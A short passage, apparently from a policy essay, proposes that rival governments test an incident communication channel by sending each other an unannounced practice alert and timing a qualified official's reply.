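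Rivals could still use the incident channel for a small first test of readiness. Each government could send the other an unannounced practice alert and measure how long a qualified official takes to reply. The test would not reveal which power stations are weak, and both sides would know the result.
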